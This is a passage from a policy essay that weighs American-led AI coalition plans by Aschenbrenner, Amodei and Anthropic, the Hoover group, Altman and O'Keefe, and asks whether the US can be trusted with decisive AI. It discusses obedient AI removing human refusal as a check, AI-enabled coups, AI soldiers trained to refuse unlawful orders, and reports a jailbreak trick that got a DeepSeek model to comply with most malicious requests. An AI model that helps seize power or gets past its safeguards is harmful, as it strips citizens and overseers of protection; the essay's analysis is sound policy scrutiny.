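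This arithmetic assumes that whatever made the checks work will still be there. They worked in large part because people could refuse orders. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general refused and resigned, and his deputy also refused. The third official in line carried out the order, but the refusals had alerted the public, and Nixon resigned within a year. If AI systems trained to obey had held those jobs, they would have carried out the order at once, and perhaps nobody outside the government would have noticed.

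In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner himself describes this change under a dictator, for whom obedient machines would mean "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions". He applies the same reasoning to company heads in a footnote in *The Project*, arguing that a chief executive could stage a coup without the staff's cooperation because AI would already have replaced most of them. Elsewhere in the series, he writes that "whoever controls superintelligence" could quite possibly overthrow the US government.

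"Whoever" has to include a president, because the machines would obey a president as readily as anyone else. Fisher makes the general point in *Liberty by Design* that institutions often avoid illegal acts because their employees might refuse to take part, and that automation would remove this protection.

The OpenAI episode fits this account better than Aschenbrenner's. The board had the formal power to fire Altman, but it lost because 700 people could threaten to stop working. The episode is a good example of a new institution failing, as Aschenbrenner says, and also shows how much power employees have while an organization still needs them.

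Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence with the American military, which could already kill nearly every civilian in the country, or seize power, "if it wanted to". But the military has more than a million people, and very many of them would have to want to do this. As a reader commented under *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, nobody can use nuclear weapons to create their personal utopia, whereas a superintelligence that obeyed its owner could help to build one. The nuclear chain of command is also an odd example of restraint, since a president can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

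The Project would even weaken some of the remaining human checks. To keep out spies, Aschenbrenner wants researchers to face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and restrictions on leaving. These measures make sense against Chinese intelligence, but they would also make it harder for the few hundred people who understood the AI best to quit in protest or warn anyone outside.

### The best reply on his behalf

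Aschenbrenner answered this when he spoke to Patel, but not in the two chapters. He told Patel that AI police and soldiers should believe in the Constitution as a Supreme Court justice does, and should disobey unlawful orders. He also wants each political party to have its own superintelligence.

If this worked, AI officials could be a better check on a president than human officials. Nobody could threaten an AI's family or offer it a promotion. The third official Nixon asked obeyed him, but replacing one AI official with another wouldn't help a president if they all refused.

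The million AIs would probably all have the same training, so whoever could change that training could change how all of them behave at once. By contrast, a president who wants human soldiers to break the law has to persuade a great many of them separately. Aschenbrenner told Patel that alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, would let the CCP build loyal robots and the United States build law-abiding ones. Solving alignment therefore doesn't settle who chooses what the AI is loyal to. He also writes in *Superalignment* that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a superhuman AI will "follow the law", though he expects researchers to find a way.

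Giving each party its own superintelligence would help the opposition spot abuses and argue against them. But Aschenbrenner also told Patel that only the government would get to build robot armies, so the opposition would still have no military force of its own.

His other defense compares the US government with private companies. He argues that somebody will command superintelligence, and that a chief executive doesn't face voters or need Senate confirmation. He told Patel that "the crazy bet" is the one on a private company's chief executive. This is the better of his two arguments because it works even if the Constitution is a weak protection, provided that company boards are weaker.

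Patel preferred to have several private companies deploy AI widely under some government oversight, so that nobody held all of it. He asked why anyone who wanted to stop a top-down state from winning would hand the most important technology in history to a top-down government. Dubach similarly argues that a follower of Burke would want the state to move slowly and several private efforts to continue, and would distrust a crash program under a single command. Aschenbrenner replied to Patel that only two or three companies would be involved anyway, and that they would race one another while China stole their work. Patel granted that Aschenbrenner might have a point if AI went from human level to far beyond it within a year.

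So the comparison may show that a government project is the least bad option if AI advances very quickly. It doesn't show that the project would be safe, and it gives no reason to delay designing checks on it until it has begun.

### Whether the essays helped to start the race

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that he helps to create the race he describes, and other readers thought so too. One wrote in the discussion of *Former OpenAI Superalignment Researcher* that "maps pull the territory", and thought Aschenbrenner had anticipated the criticism and deflected it by calling his view realism. Aschenbrenner writes in *The Project* that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", but he also makes recommendations and was trying to get people to act on them. A heading in the same chapter reads "Why The Project is the only way", and *V. Parting Thoughts* includes "America must lead" among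 the core tenets of what he calls AGI Realism.

Patel asked him about this, since people in China would read the essays too. Aschenbrenner called it a tough trade-off. He thought the secret was already out and that the United States couldn't prepare without much wider public understanding. He could only hope that the essays would have more readers at home than in China. That is a reasonable defense, but it concedes that publishing had a downside. It is hard to know whether the essays changed anything in Beijing.

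Aschenbrenner has bet on his own forecast. Fortune (2026) reported in March that his investment fund had about $5.5 billion of exposure to American shares and that almost all of his own money was in it. The fund buys shares in chipmakers, infrastructure and power companies that should gain from AI. He therefore stands to profit from much of the construction he called for, though the investment also suggests that he meant what he wrote.

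### The Project in late 2026

Early critics doubted Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts more than his political argument. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, wrote that the forecast of human-level AI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. That doubt looks weaker now, since most of the technical forecasts that Dubach checked have held up. For example, Aschenbrenner expected models to improve greatly if they could spend longer on a problem, and within months OpenAI released a model of that kind.

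By May 2026, the labs had not merged into a government project, Congress had not appropriated trillions for one, and no coalition of democracies had formed to build superintelligence. In November 2025 the Trump administration ordered a program to speed up science with AI, in language that recalled the Manhattan Project, but it left the labs as they were. That month it also approved the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Aschenbrenner had warned against building the key data centers in the Gulf.

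The labs are still separate companies in December 2026. The nearest thing to The Project is a set of contracts, such as Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the Defense Department. A two-year scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum rated Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project as open because its deadline of 2027 or 2028 hadn't passed, and that rating is still fair. Aschenbrenner seems to have said little in public since 2024 about whether American institutions are up to the job.

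He told Patel that he expected the government to act late and somewhat chaotically, as it had over COVID. His safeguards, such as confirmation hearings and agreements with allies, take months to put in place, so a project that officials put together in a few weeks of alarm would probably start without them. If the government never steps in, the company heads he trusted least will be in charge when superintelligence arrives.

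### Which forms of reliance the plan needs

Aschenbrenner's plan needs all five forms of reliance on the United States, but he argues in any detail for only one of them, that American institutions can stop a bad leader. His evidence is their long record of doing so, which comes from a time when leaders needed other people's cooperation. He relies on the same argument for Americans' safety from their own government, and beyond it he offers only his hope in the wisdom of the Framers.

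Aschenbrenner mostly does not question American conduct abroad. He wants the United States to enforce limits on other countries' superintelligence, which he accepts will take some coercion, and he trusts Washington to go no further. He bases its standing to make such rules on the nuclear precedent, where, he told Patel, the United States led and built a new world order around a deal that worked.

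The part of Aschenbrenner's case with the least support is its assumption that the United States will keep its promises, though both tiers of the coalition and the eventual offer to China depend on it. When Patel asked whether any promise to China could be credible, Aschenbrenner said, "You'll have AIs to help you enforce stuff." The Quebec Agreement, his model for the inner tier, is a discouraging precedent. In 1946, when American democracy was working normally, Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. Most members had never heard of the agreement. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952, but an ally two years behind in superintelligence might never get the chance to catch up.

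## How Amodei and Anthropic have treated the risk from democracies themselves

Amodei has written much more than Aschenbrenner about what a democracy might do with powerful AI, and nearly all of it dates from 2026. In 2024 he saw democracies mainly as the remedy for AI-backed tyranny. By January 2026 he worried that they might become a source of it, and in June he proposed laws to prevent that. His coalition plan would require every member to have such laws, but it doesn't specify who would check on the United States.

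### Democracies as the remedy

*Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, proposed that the coalition use military superiority built on AI to pressure other countries, while offering a share of AI's benefits to any country that backed its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off accepting the offer than competing with a stronger enemy.

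Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy, and he thought democracy's triumph was far from guaranteed. But the dangers he had in mind came mostly from autocracies, which might conquer democracies or undermine them from outside. He later recalled that he had pictured authoritarian governments as the ones who would use AI to watch and repress their citizens. He was hopeful about politics inside democracies, where he thought AI could make courts more impartial and public services easier to use. He gave little attention to the possibility that a democracy might join the coalition and later stop being one.

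In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that came close to the best American ones, Amodei wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He described two possible worlds for 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have powerful AI, and he feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses. If export controls kept China from getting the chips, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a while, and they might make that lead last.

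Amodei wanted the one-sided world. He wrote that the purpose was to keep China from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should still benefit from AI in medicine and science. But the United States and its allies would be militarily dominant in that world, and he didn't discuss what would restrain them.

### Democracies as a threat

Amodei took this up a year later in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he ranked the democracies that compete in AI second among the threats, after the CCP. Democracies normally have safeguards that stop the army and the intelligence agencies from turning on the population. For the United States, he cited the Fourth Amendment and the Posse Comitatus Act, an 1878 law that mostly bars the army from enforcing domestic law. He argued that AI tools need so few operators that a government might use them to get around these safeguards. He added that some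 of the safeguards "are already gradually eroding in some democracies", but didn't say which democracies.

Amodei compared armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs to fight infection but which can also attack it. Suppressing the immune system treats autoimmune disease but leaves the patient more open to infection. Limits on a democracy's use of AI could similarly leave it more vulnerable to China if China accepted no such limits, so Amodei had to decide which limits justified that risk.

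Amodei concluded that a democracy may defend itself with AI "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He therefore called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines". He considered fully autonomous weapons and AI that plans military strategy harder cases, since a democracy under attack has good reason to use both. For those he asked for great caution, and for oversight that might involve branches of government other than the executive.

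Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons was that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". Suppose each person needed to carry out an unlawful order has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 27% (1 − 0.9^3) if the order needs three people, and about 96% if it needs 30. In a real army people copy one another, so the difference would be smaller, and a single refusal doesn't always stop an order. But a government that replaced 30 soldiers with three drone operators would remove most of the protection that refusals offer, without repealing any law.

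The rule is hard to apply. Read literally, it forbids any step towards autocracy, which might rule out some ordinary police work, but a looser reading allows anything that leaves the country less repressive than China. Unless Congress or a court steps in, the government that wants to run the program will choose between these readings. Amodei seems to have recognized this, because he also said he would support new civil liberties laws or perhaps a constitutional amendment.

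The red line on surveillance also covers only domestic surveillance. American law gives foreigners abroad much less protection from American spying than it gives Americans. In 2013, German media reported that the US National Security Agency had monitored the phone of Angela Merkel, who led one of America's closest allies. A rule against domestic surveillance wouldn't stop the United States from using AI to monitor the whole German public. Amodei's proposed international taboo on large-scale AI surveillance might cover this, but the United States would have to accept a limit on its own intelligence agencies.

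In a footnote to the same essay, Amodei wrote that export controls could slow autocracies for only a few years, because after that they would build their own chips. That helps his case, because others would have to trust the United States to restrain itself for less time. But if the lead reinforced itself, as he also feared, it could outlast the chip shortage that produced it.

Amodei also described a slower danger, that democracy may stop functioning if AI takes away the leverage ordinary people have because the economy needs their work. He thinks democracy ultimately depends on that leverage. He worried too that spending on data centers was tying technology companies' interests to the government's, and said the companies had already become reluctant to criticize the government. These problems would arise first in the United States, because it has the most AI companies.

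### Two scenarios in which America stays the same

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, barely discusses the risk from democracies themselves. It explains that repression used to need human enforcers and that AI may replace them, but it applies this point only to authoritarian regimes. Anthropic wants responsibility for shaping AI to rest with "democratically elected governments", which would include an electoral democracy with weak courts.

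The paper's two scenarios differ in how well the United States enforces its chip controls. If it enforces them well, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. Otherwise, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and Chinese companies win customers around the world with cheaper systems. The United States is a democracy in both scenarios, and Anthropic expects a commanding American lead to produce AI that protects civil liberties.

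A third scenario would add only a worse American government to Anthropic's own assumptions. The United States would have the same 12 to 24 month lead, and Anthropic thinks that a government could field a new military capability within weeks. A president who had stopped obeying the courts would therefore have time to deploy several generations of tools that no other country could counter. The lead would also be near its widest when one administration might have to hand over power to another after the November 2028 presidential election.

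Anthropic's paper comes closest to this subject when it lists "resilience" as one of four fronts of the competition with China, alongside intelligence, domestic adoption and global distribution. It defines resilience as keeping political stability through the economic transition, and calls this important but outside its focus. Stability is also the wrong measure of whether a country stays democratic, because a government that jailed its critics might be very stable, and China could do well on this front.

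In fairness, *2028* is a policy paper about export controls, and it cites *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which Amodei had raised the risk from democracies four months earlier. Part of its argument doesn't depend on how democratic the United States is. Anthropic expects a close race to push companies into releasing models before they are safe. *2028* reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. In one test, a DeepSeek model went along with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

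That is a good reason to prefer American labs to Chinese ones on safety, though the incident that helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown involved an American lab, OpenAI. Still, someone who read just *2028* would conclude that democracies can lose only by letting China catch up.

### The laws Amodei proposed in June

A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei returned to the domestic danger and proposed four measures. He thought modern democracies had mostly kept state power in balance, but that AI could let a government get around the existing protections quickly or secretly.

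Most importantly, Amodei wants fully autonomous weapons, and any system that directs them, to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A court or legal review panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the systems to seek out and obey legitimate oversight, or both.

A drone army that shut down on a judge's order could make American courts stronger, because it would give them a power they have never had. Federal judges rely on the US Marshals to enforce their orders, and the marshals belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president. If the marshals refused to act, a judge would have few other options.

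But the executive branch would buy the weapons, write their specifications and maintain them, so a president who wanted to remove the switch would have plenty of opportunities. Having to change the training as well would make the removal harder to hide. If a review panel inside the Defense Department held the switch, it would work for the person it was supposed to stop, so the judicial version is much better.

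Amodei would also ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, including by the police. This is the simplest of his measures, and people would notice if the government broke the ban. Its value would depend on its exceptions. The Posse Comitatus Act has a large one, because the Insurrection Act lets a president send troops into American cities in some circumstances. A weapons ban with the same exception would fail in the case that worries him.

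The third measure would close the data broker loophole, which lets agencies buy data that Americans have shared with private companies and analyze it in bulk. AI makes that analysis far more revealing. The House of Representatives passed a bill against such purchases in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it in that Congress. Closing the loophole would leave open another one that Amodei had described in January, which is that the government could record every conversation on the street itself, without buying any data.

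The most original proposal would give any person or organization facing government action a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government used against them. If the government used a system that could read a million documents overnight in a tax case, the taxpayer would have a right to one that could do the same. If the best model were secret, the government would have to share it or not use it in that case. This would help people who can get into court, but not people who don't know the government is watching them.

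None of the four measures covers propaganda, even though Amodei had called it one of two bright red lines in January. A law against it would be hard to write, because elected officials have to persuade the public and many people use AI to draft speeches.

Congress would have to pass all of these measures, and then either the president would have to sign limits on the presidency or Congress would have to override a veto. Anthropic released two detailed proposals with the essay, one on testing AI models and one on job losses, and promised to put substantial money behind them. It didn't prioritize the civil liberties measures, which were only a list of ideas.

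### Who would judge the United States

The June essay makes these protections a condition of joining the coalition. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and Amodei says they "must have safeguards similar to those" he proposes for the United States. He also says the coalition would rest on sovereign states, "with each nation retaining full authority over its own affairs".

The two statements can be consistent, since countries often accept conditions to join an organization and still remain sovereign. But somebody has to decide whether a member meets the conditions, and Amodei doesn't name a judge, an inspection procedure or a penalty.

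By Amodei's own description, the United States would fail the test at the outset. He writes that current law allows the bulk data purchases he wants to stop, and that existing constitutional protections aren't fully equipped for AI. Yet he expects the coalition to start with democracies, which would be "naturally amenable to joining". He mentions its standards when he discusses countries that would join later, so the founders would in effect admit themselves.

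The coalition's obvious penalty would be to cut off a member's access to chips and AI. That would be a serious threat to a small country, but it makes little sense against the United States, because the coalition would lose most of its best AI companies and probably its lead over China. The allies have some leverage because American chipmakers need their machines and factories, but Amodei doesn't propose that they use it to penalize the United States. His plan for mutual defense might even make them more reluctant to do so, because a government that relied on American intelligence, drones and classified computing power would hesitate to accuse Washington of repression.

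In practice, the United States would probably judge the other members, and only American voters, courts and legislators would judge the United States. The survival of those institutions is in doubt, so without an outside judge, the membership condition amounts to assuming that the United States will stay a liberal democracy.

A written standard can be useful even when nobody enforces it. In 1975 the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia signed the Helsinki Final Act, which included human rights promises that were not legally binding. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague then formed groups to document how their governments broke those promises. American lawyers and journalists could use a coalition's standard in the same way, and they would be working in a much freer country. But the dissidents waited more than a decade for results, and an American lead of 12 to 24 months might end before the standard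 had any effect.

### What changed in the autumn

In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wanted companies to slow down. The dangers he listed at the start were loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. He linked to his January essay, which had a whole section on the seizure of power by governments, but left that danger off the list.

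According to Bauschard's summary, Amodei still held that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Bauschard quotes his warning that Chinese projects could otherwise "militarily dominate democracies". He complains that Amodei "imagines a technological revolution without a corresponding political revolution", because in the passages on China these otherwise uncontrollable systems remain obedient tools of familiar states. This is a fair criticism of how the September essay treats China, but less fair to Amodei's work as a whole, since in January and June he did worry that AI would change politics inside democracies.

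In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. All five are about how companies build AI. He repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also wanted the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and applauded the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

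One part of the November essay does bear on the division of power. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei thinks a federal AI law should mostly set minimum requirements, so that states can go further in most areas. If the federal government stopped enforcing its rules, California could still have its own. But such state laws restrain companies and wouldn't limit how the military or the intelligence agencies use a model.

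The autumn proposals would have governments help set the pace of AI, which would give a bad government more power to abuse. Amodei had recognized this problem in June, when he asked for a federal power to block dangerous models. He wanted that power to cover only four kinds of risk, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The concern is practical, because Anthropic has since had disputes with the US government. But the embedded evaluators he outlined would watch only the companies, so nobody would have the same access to an intelligence agency that used the companies' models.

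### Legitimacy and American conduct abroad

In the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, Jordan Ryan agrees with Amodei about the scale of the danger but objects to the coalition's limited membership. If the risks are that large, Ryan argues, AI governance can't be limited to a single group of democracies. A poor country with a weak health system might suffer most from an AI-designed pathogen, but under Amodei's plan it would have little say over the safety standards unless it joined the coalition on terms that others had written.

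Ryan wants the United Nations General Assembly to start work on verifying frontier AI before the next big advance. The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would take a central part in setting standards. A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

The usual reply is that the General Assembly works slowly and includes China, Russia and many other governments that would like to use AI for surveillance. The nuclear precedent is also discouraging, because international inspectors check the nuclear programs of most countries, but the five recognized nuclear powers choose which of their facilities to open. A UN body for AI might constrain the United States as little as Amodei's coalition would. Even so, Ryan is right that other countries have no particular reason to accept American rules as fair, and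 Amodei's hope that the whole world will eventually join only partly answers this. Amodei has moved a little in Ryan's direction. In January he was skeptical of most international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for biological weapons, but by November he was calling for coordination with China.

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* accuses Amodei of drawing the wrong lesson from his own warnings. It argues that if AI is as dangerous as its makers believe, competition between great powers is "suicidally reckless", and only international cooperation can make AI safe. Amodei answers that authoritarian states would keep developing AI if democracies stopped. That is plausible, but it depends on what each side could verify about the other.

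The charge of nationalism raises the harder question of whether liberal democracy at home restrains American behavior abroad. In 1954 the CIA helped to overthrow Guatemala's elected government. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq because of weapons that turned out not to exist. The United States was by almost any definition a liberal democracy at the time, with working courts, and voters reelected President Bush the next year. The safeguards that Amodei proposed in June would not have prevented the invasion, even if all of them had been in force.

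His rule against resembling autocracies doesn't clearly forbid such a war either. He also wants democracies to use their intelligence services "to disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and has suggested that people may be unable to accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. Even a dictatorship that posed no danger to the United States could reasonably see these statements as a threat.

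Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American lead would make China think its time to act was running out. Citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, he warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan or the American AI effort before the lead became permanent. If he is right, rivals who doubt that the United States will leave them alone might act even without believing that it will become a dictatorship.

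Amodei's defenders can argue that democracies have very rarely fought each other, so most coalition members would have little to fear. They can also argue that containing an autocracy is different from invading it, and that a dominant CCP would probably treat its neighbors worse. These points are reasonable, but the first doesn't apply to countries that aren't democracies, and several of those would have to join for the coalition to cover most of the world.

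### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would gain from much of what it recommends. Chip controls and action against distillation hurt its Chinese competitors, and campaigns to export American AI would bring it customers. When the June essay appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted renewed accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. An analysis from Fudan University found that the proposals "overlap closely with Anthropic's commercial interests". Fudan is in China, which the proposals would cut off from chips, so its judgment should also be treated with some caution.

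In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, while preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale. Anthropic went public that November. Karpf also attacked the comparison between the company's outside evaluators and bank supervisors, arguing that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them, while the evaluators have no such backing.

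Amodei's November proposals would partly address Karpf's point because they would write embedded evaluators into law. The point applies more strongly to the coalition's membership condition, which has neither evaluators nor penalties.

Some people outside the United States distrust the AI companies at least as much as they distrust Washington. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu fears a future in which a few companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority, and "especially" doesn't want Anthropic to control it. Liu works for a competitor, but Amodei has a similar worry, that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI.

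Anthropic benefits directly if readers believe that the American lead is vital. That doesn't make the case for the lead wrong, but the case needs support from people who don't sell AI. Commercial interest is a poor explanation for Amodei's warnings about democracies. Anthropic sells to American defense and intelligence agencies, and red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons limit what it can sell them and may offend an important customer. Commercial interest may help to explain why the warnings are missing from *2028*, a paper meant to win over Congress and the Trump administration, but the paper's narrow subject could explain that just as well.

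### Which kinds of reliance the proposals address

Amodei's proposals offer the most protection to Americans who rely on their government not to turn AI against them, and much less to people in other countries who rely on the United States.

| Form of reliance | What Amodei and Anthropic propose | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The government won't use AI against Americans | Two red lines; a ban on autonomous weapons at home; an end to bulk data purchases | Any measure on propaganda or on the government's own recordings |
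| The United States won't attack or coerce other countries | A taboo on some offensive uses of autonomous weapons; mutual defense for members | Limits on American conduct towards countries outside the coalition |
| It will keep its promises to share | Free trade in chips among members; shared benefits | Anything that binds a later president or Congress |
| It has the standing to set rules | Safeguards at home first, then an international taboo | A judge other than the United States |
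| Courts and elections can stop a bad leader | Court control over autonomous weapons; a right to equally capable AI | Protection for elections and the transfer of power |

In January, Amodei wanted democracies to draw a hard line against their own abuses first, and then use that precedent to ask the same of others. He deserves credit for that order, because it would give democracies the standing to ask. The United States hasn't yet passed the laws he had in mind, so for now it would be asking other countries to accept limits it doesn't have itself.

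The promises to allies are the weakest part of Amodei's proposal, as they were of Aschenbrenner's plan. Amodei would have coalition members share chips and defend one another, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the United States could later go back on those promises.

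## Coalition plans from policy institutes, OpenAI and the US government

Amodei would start his coalition with democracies and then admit other countries that met its standards. Some supporters of an American-led coalition would choose members differently. A coalition can admit countries because they are democracies, because Washington trusts them as allies, or because they buy American technology. Germany would qualify on all three grounds. The United Arab Emirates hosts American forces and buys American chips, so it would qualify as a partner or a customer, but not as a democracy, because it is a federation of hereditary monarchies.

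The coalition's membership rule affects what happens if the United States does not stay a liberal democracy. If members must be democracies and a US president began to ignore the courts, the United States would be violating the coalition's founding rule, and the other members could object on that basis. A rule requiring friendship with the United States would give them no such basis, because the United States can't break it. If members were simply chip customers, they would have no grounds to complain as long as the chips kept arriving.

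### The Hoover plan's three circles

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, the December 2024 plan from Zelikow and colleagues for countering hostile states' AI, has three circles of cooperation, each larger and less secret than the one inside it.

The smallest circle would do the classified work and would grow out of the AI safety institutes that the United States and the United Kingdom had recently set up. The institutes had agreed to work together and had begun testing models from three leading companies before release. Zelikow and colleagues would consider other allies case by case. They would not automatically admit all of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand, because that alliance grew out of intercepting signals in the Second World War.

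The middle circle might include a group of countries that supply AI chips and chip-making equipment, along with more countries' safety institutes. The widest circle would share scientific findings and AI's benefits with the rest of the world. China could join the suppliers' group if it created a safety institute, and it was already welcome in the scientific work. So Zelikow and colleagues choose partners mainly by trust and ability, even though they write of securing "democratic advantage". Being a democracy would surely help a country join the inner circle, but they don't require it.

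They argue for a coalition over a purely national effort on practical grounds. The best AI researchers come from many countries, and enough of them must believe that the work makes more than one country safer. The chips and the machines that make them also come from several countries, and the United States may not find enough sites and electricity for data centers alone. These are good reasons for Washington to keep its allies, but they didn't protect the starting point for long. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

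The inner circle would also have to build dangerous AI to study it, including models "designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm". Zelikow and colleagues call this morally challenging but necessary. They want the US government to have substantial power over the companies involved, and they count the 1950 Defense Production Act as an asset. They read it as allowing a president to compel companies to take part, commandeer chips from Nvidia, pool several companies' computing power, and demand information about what any company was doing.

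In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills, largely because Congress hadn't authorized it. Congress has already granted the powers that Zelikow and colleagues point to, so a court would have less reason to stop a president who used them.

Another part of their plan depends on presidential power alone. In October 2024, President Biden signed a memorandum that organized the government's testing of AI for security threats. Zelikow and colleagues write that it "carries the force of law unless rescinded by the next president". They cite this to support the government's authority, but it also gives allies reason for concern, since a president could end the arrangement alone.

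The plan never discusses how the US government might misuse the models or the powers. It comes closest when it advises against relying too much on "nationalization or blunt coercion", but only because the companies need to flourish. It leaves democratic governance to weigh the risks of AI against its benefits, which assumes that democratic governance is working.

The plan relies on the United States in four of the five ways. Americans would have to trust their government with models built to do harm, and other countries would have to trust it not to use those models against them. Partners would need Washington to keep sharing what it learned. Courts and elections would have to restrain a president who held all these powers. The plan depends less on American standing, because the safety standards would begin as voluntary guidance. Zelikow and colleagues touch on the risk that the United States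 will let down its allies, acknowledging that American leaders may put America first and recalling that nuclear cooperation with Britain broke down for a time. They don't address the risk that the government will turn on its own citizens.

### Altman's "democratic AI"

OpenAI's Sam Altman described his proposed coalition in terms of democracy from the start. In his July 2024 op-ed for The Washington Post, *Who will control the future of AI?* (2024), he called the title question the most urgent of the time, and he told Axios (2024) that the answer should be a "U.S.-led global coalition". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future*, he saw two possible futures, one in which the United States and its allies lead and another in which authoritarian countries use AI to consolidate their power.

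He proposed four steps. American companies would improve their defenses against hackers, and the country would build many more data centers and power plants. The government would set clear rules on exports and foreign investment, keeping some chips, code and training data at home. An international body that included the Global South would set standards. He modeled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, and ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names. The Decoder noted that much of this would also benefit OpenAI.

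Altman warned that if authoritarian governments led in AI, they would force companies to hand over their users' data and find new ways to spy on their own citizens. But American law already lets intelligence agencies compel US companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. Unlike in China, a court oversees this program, but that difference lasts only as long as the government obeys the court. In presenting a choice between two futures, Altman also leaves out a third, in which the United States leads the coalition and its rulers use AI to entrench themselves.

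He argued that democratic AI was ahead because the American political system had let companies, entrepreneurs and academics innovate freely. If so, the durability assumption would be somewhat safer, since an American government that destroyed democracy would eventually lose the lead as well. But the evidence for this is weak. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier under the CCP and with far fewer chips. Even if repression did slow American research, the slowdown might take years to matter, and the government could use a decisive lead to do damage before then.

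The "democratic" condition has also been loose in practice. When OpenAI began offering data centers on democratic terms in 2025, the first partner it announced was the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy.

By July 2026, Altman was describing membership differently. In a Financial Times op-ed, which SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) summarized, he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and provide AI to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". He also argued that no single country should dominate AI. The forum could restrain AI companies if rivalry pushed them to race unsafely, though SiliconANGLE pointed out that nobody yet knows how to check what a company trains inside its data centers.

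A test based on following rules is easier to apply than one based on democracy, but the country leading the forum would also control the supply. Weeks earlier, Washington had briefly restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Both of Altman's proposals depend on the United States continuing to supply its partners and having the standing to write rules for them. The 2024 version also depends on the United States not using AI against its own citizens, and therefore on its courts and elections, because that restraint is what makes one future better than the other. The failures he worried about were authoritarian governments taking the lead and, later, companies racing.

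### Chips for Peace and the commitments it asks of Washington

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI, asked much more of the United States. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed that members make three commitments:

- They would regulate their own frontier AI to prevent catastrophes, such as a terrorist using it to make a pathogen or a company losing control of an AI agent.
- The countries that gained most from AI would share the benefits, perhaps as cash, cheap access to models or computing capacity set aside for poorer members.
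- Members would together keep other countries from building high-risk AI, mainly by withholding chips and cloud computing.

The commitments support one another. A share of the benefits compensates countries for accepting regulation, and the chip controls stop outsiders from undercutting those that do. O'Keefe thought the United States and its democratic allies could enforce this arrangement because together they contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain.

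The United States would have to keep the same commitments as every other member. An international organization would publish the standards and could send experts to evaluate each member. Members would also assess one another, as countries already do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and software. O'Keefe also wants procedures that "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", of which the United States would be by far the most powerful.

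But the system is weakest where it would apply to the United States. O'Keefe expects influential members, including the United States, to use their own intelligence agencies and diplomats to catch violations, so the member with the most power to break the rules would also be one of the main investigators. He designs benefit-sharing so that a poorer country couldn't take the chips or models and then leave the agreement. He gives less attention to the risk that a rich country stops sharing, which would do the poorer members at least as much harm.

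O'Keefe does discuss another way the United States could fail. He writes that the framework probably works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. If a government builds its own frontier AI for national security, it may be harder to get that government to apply the rules to itself, and it may also be lenient with a favored company. He treats American failure more seriously than Altman or Zelikow and colleagues do.

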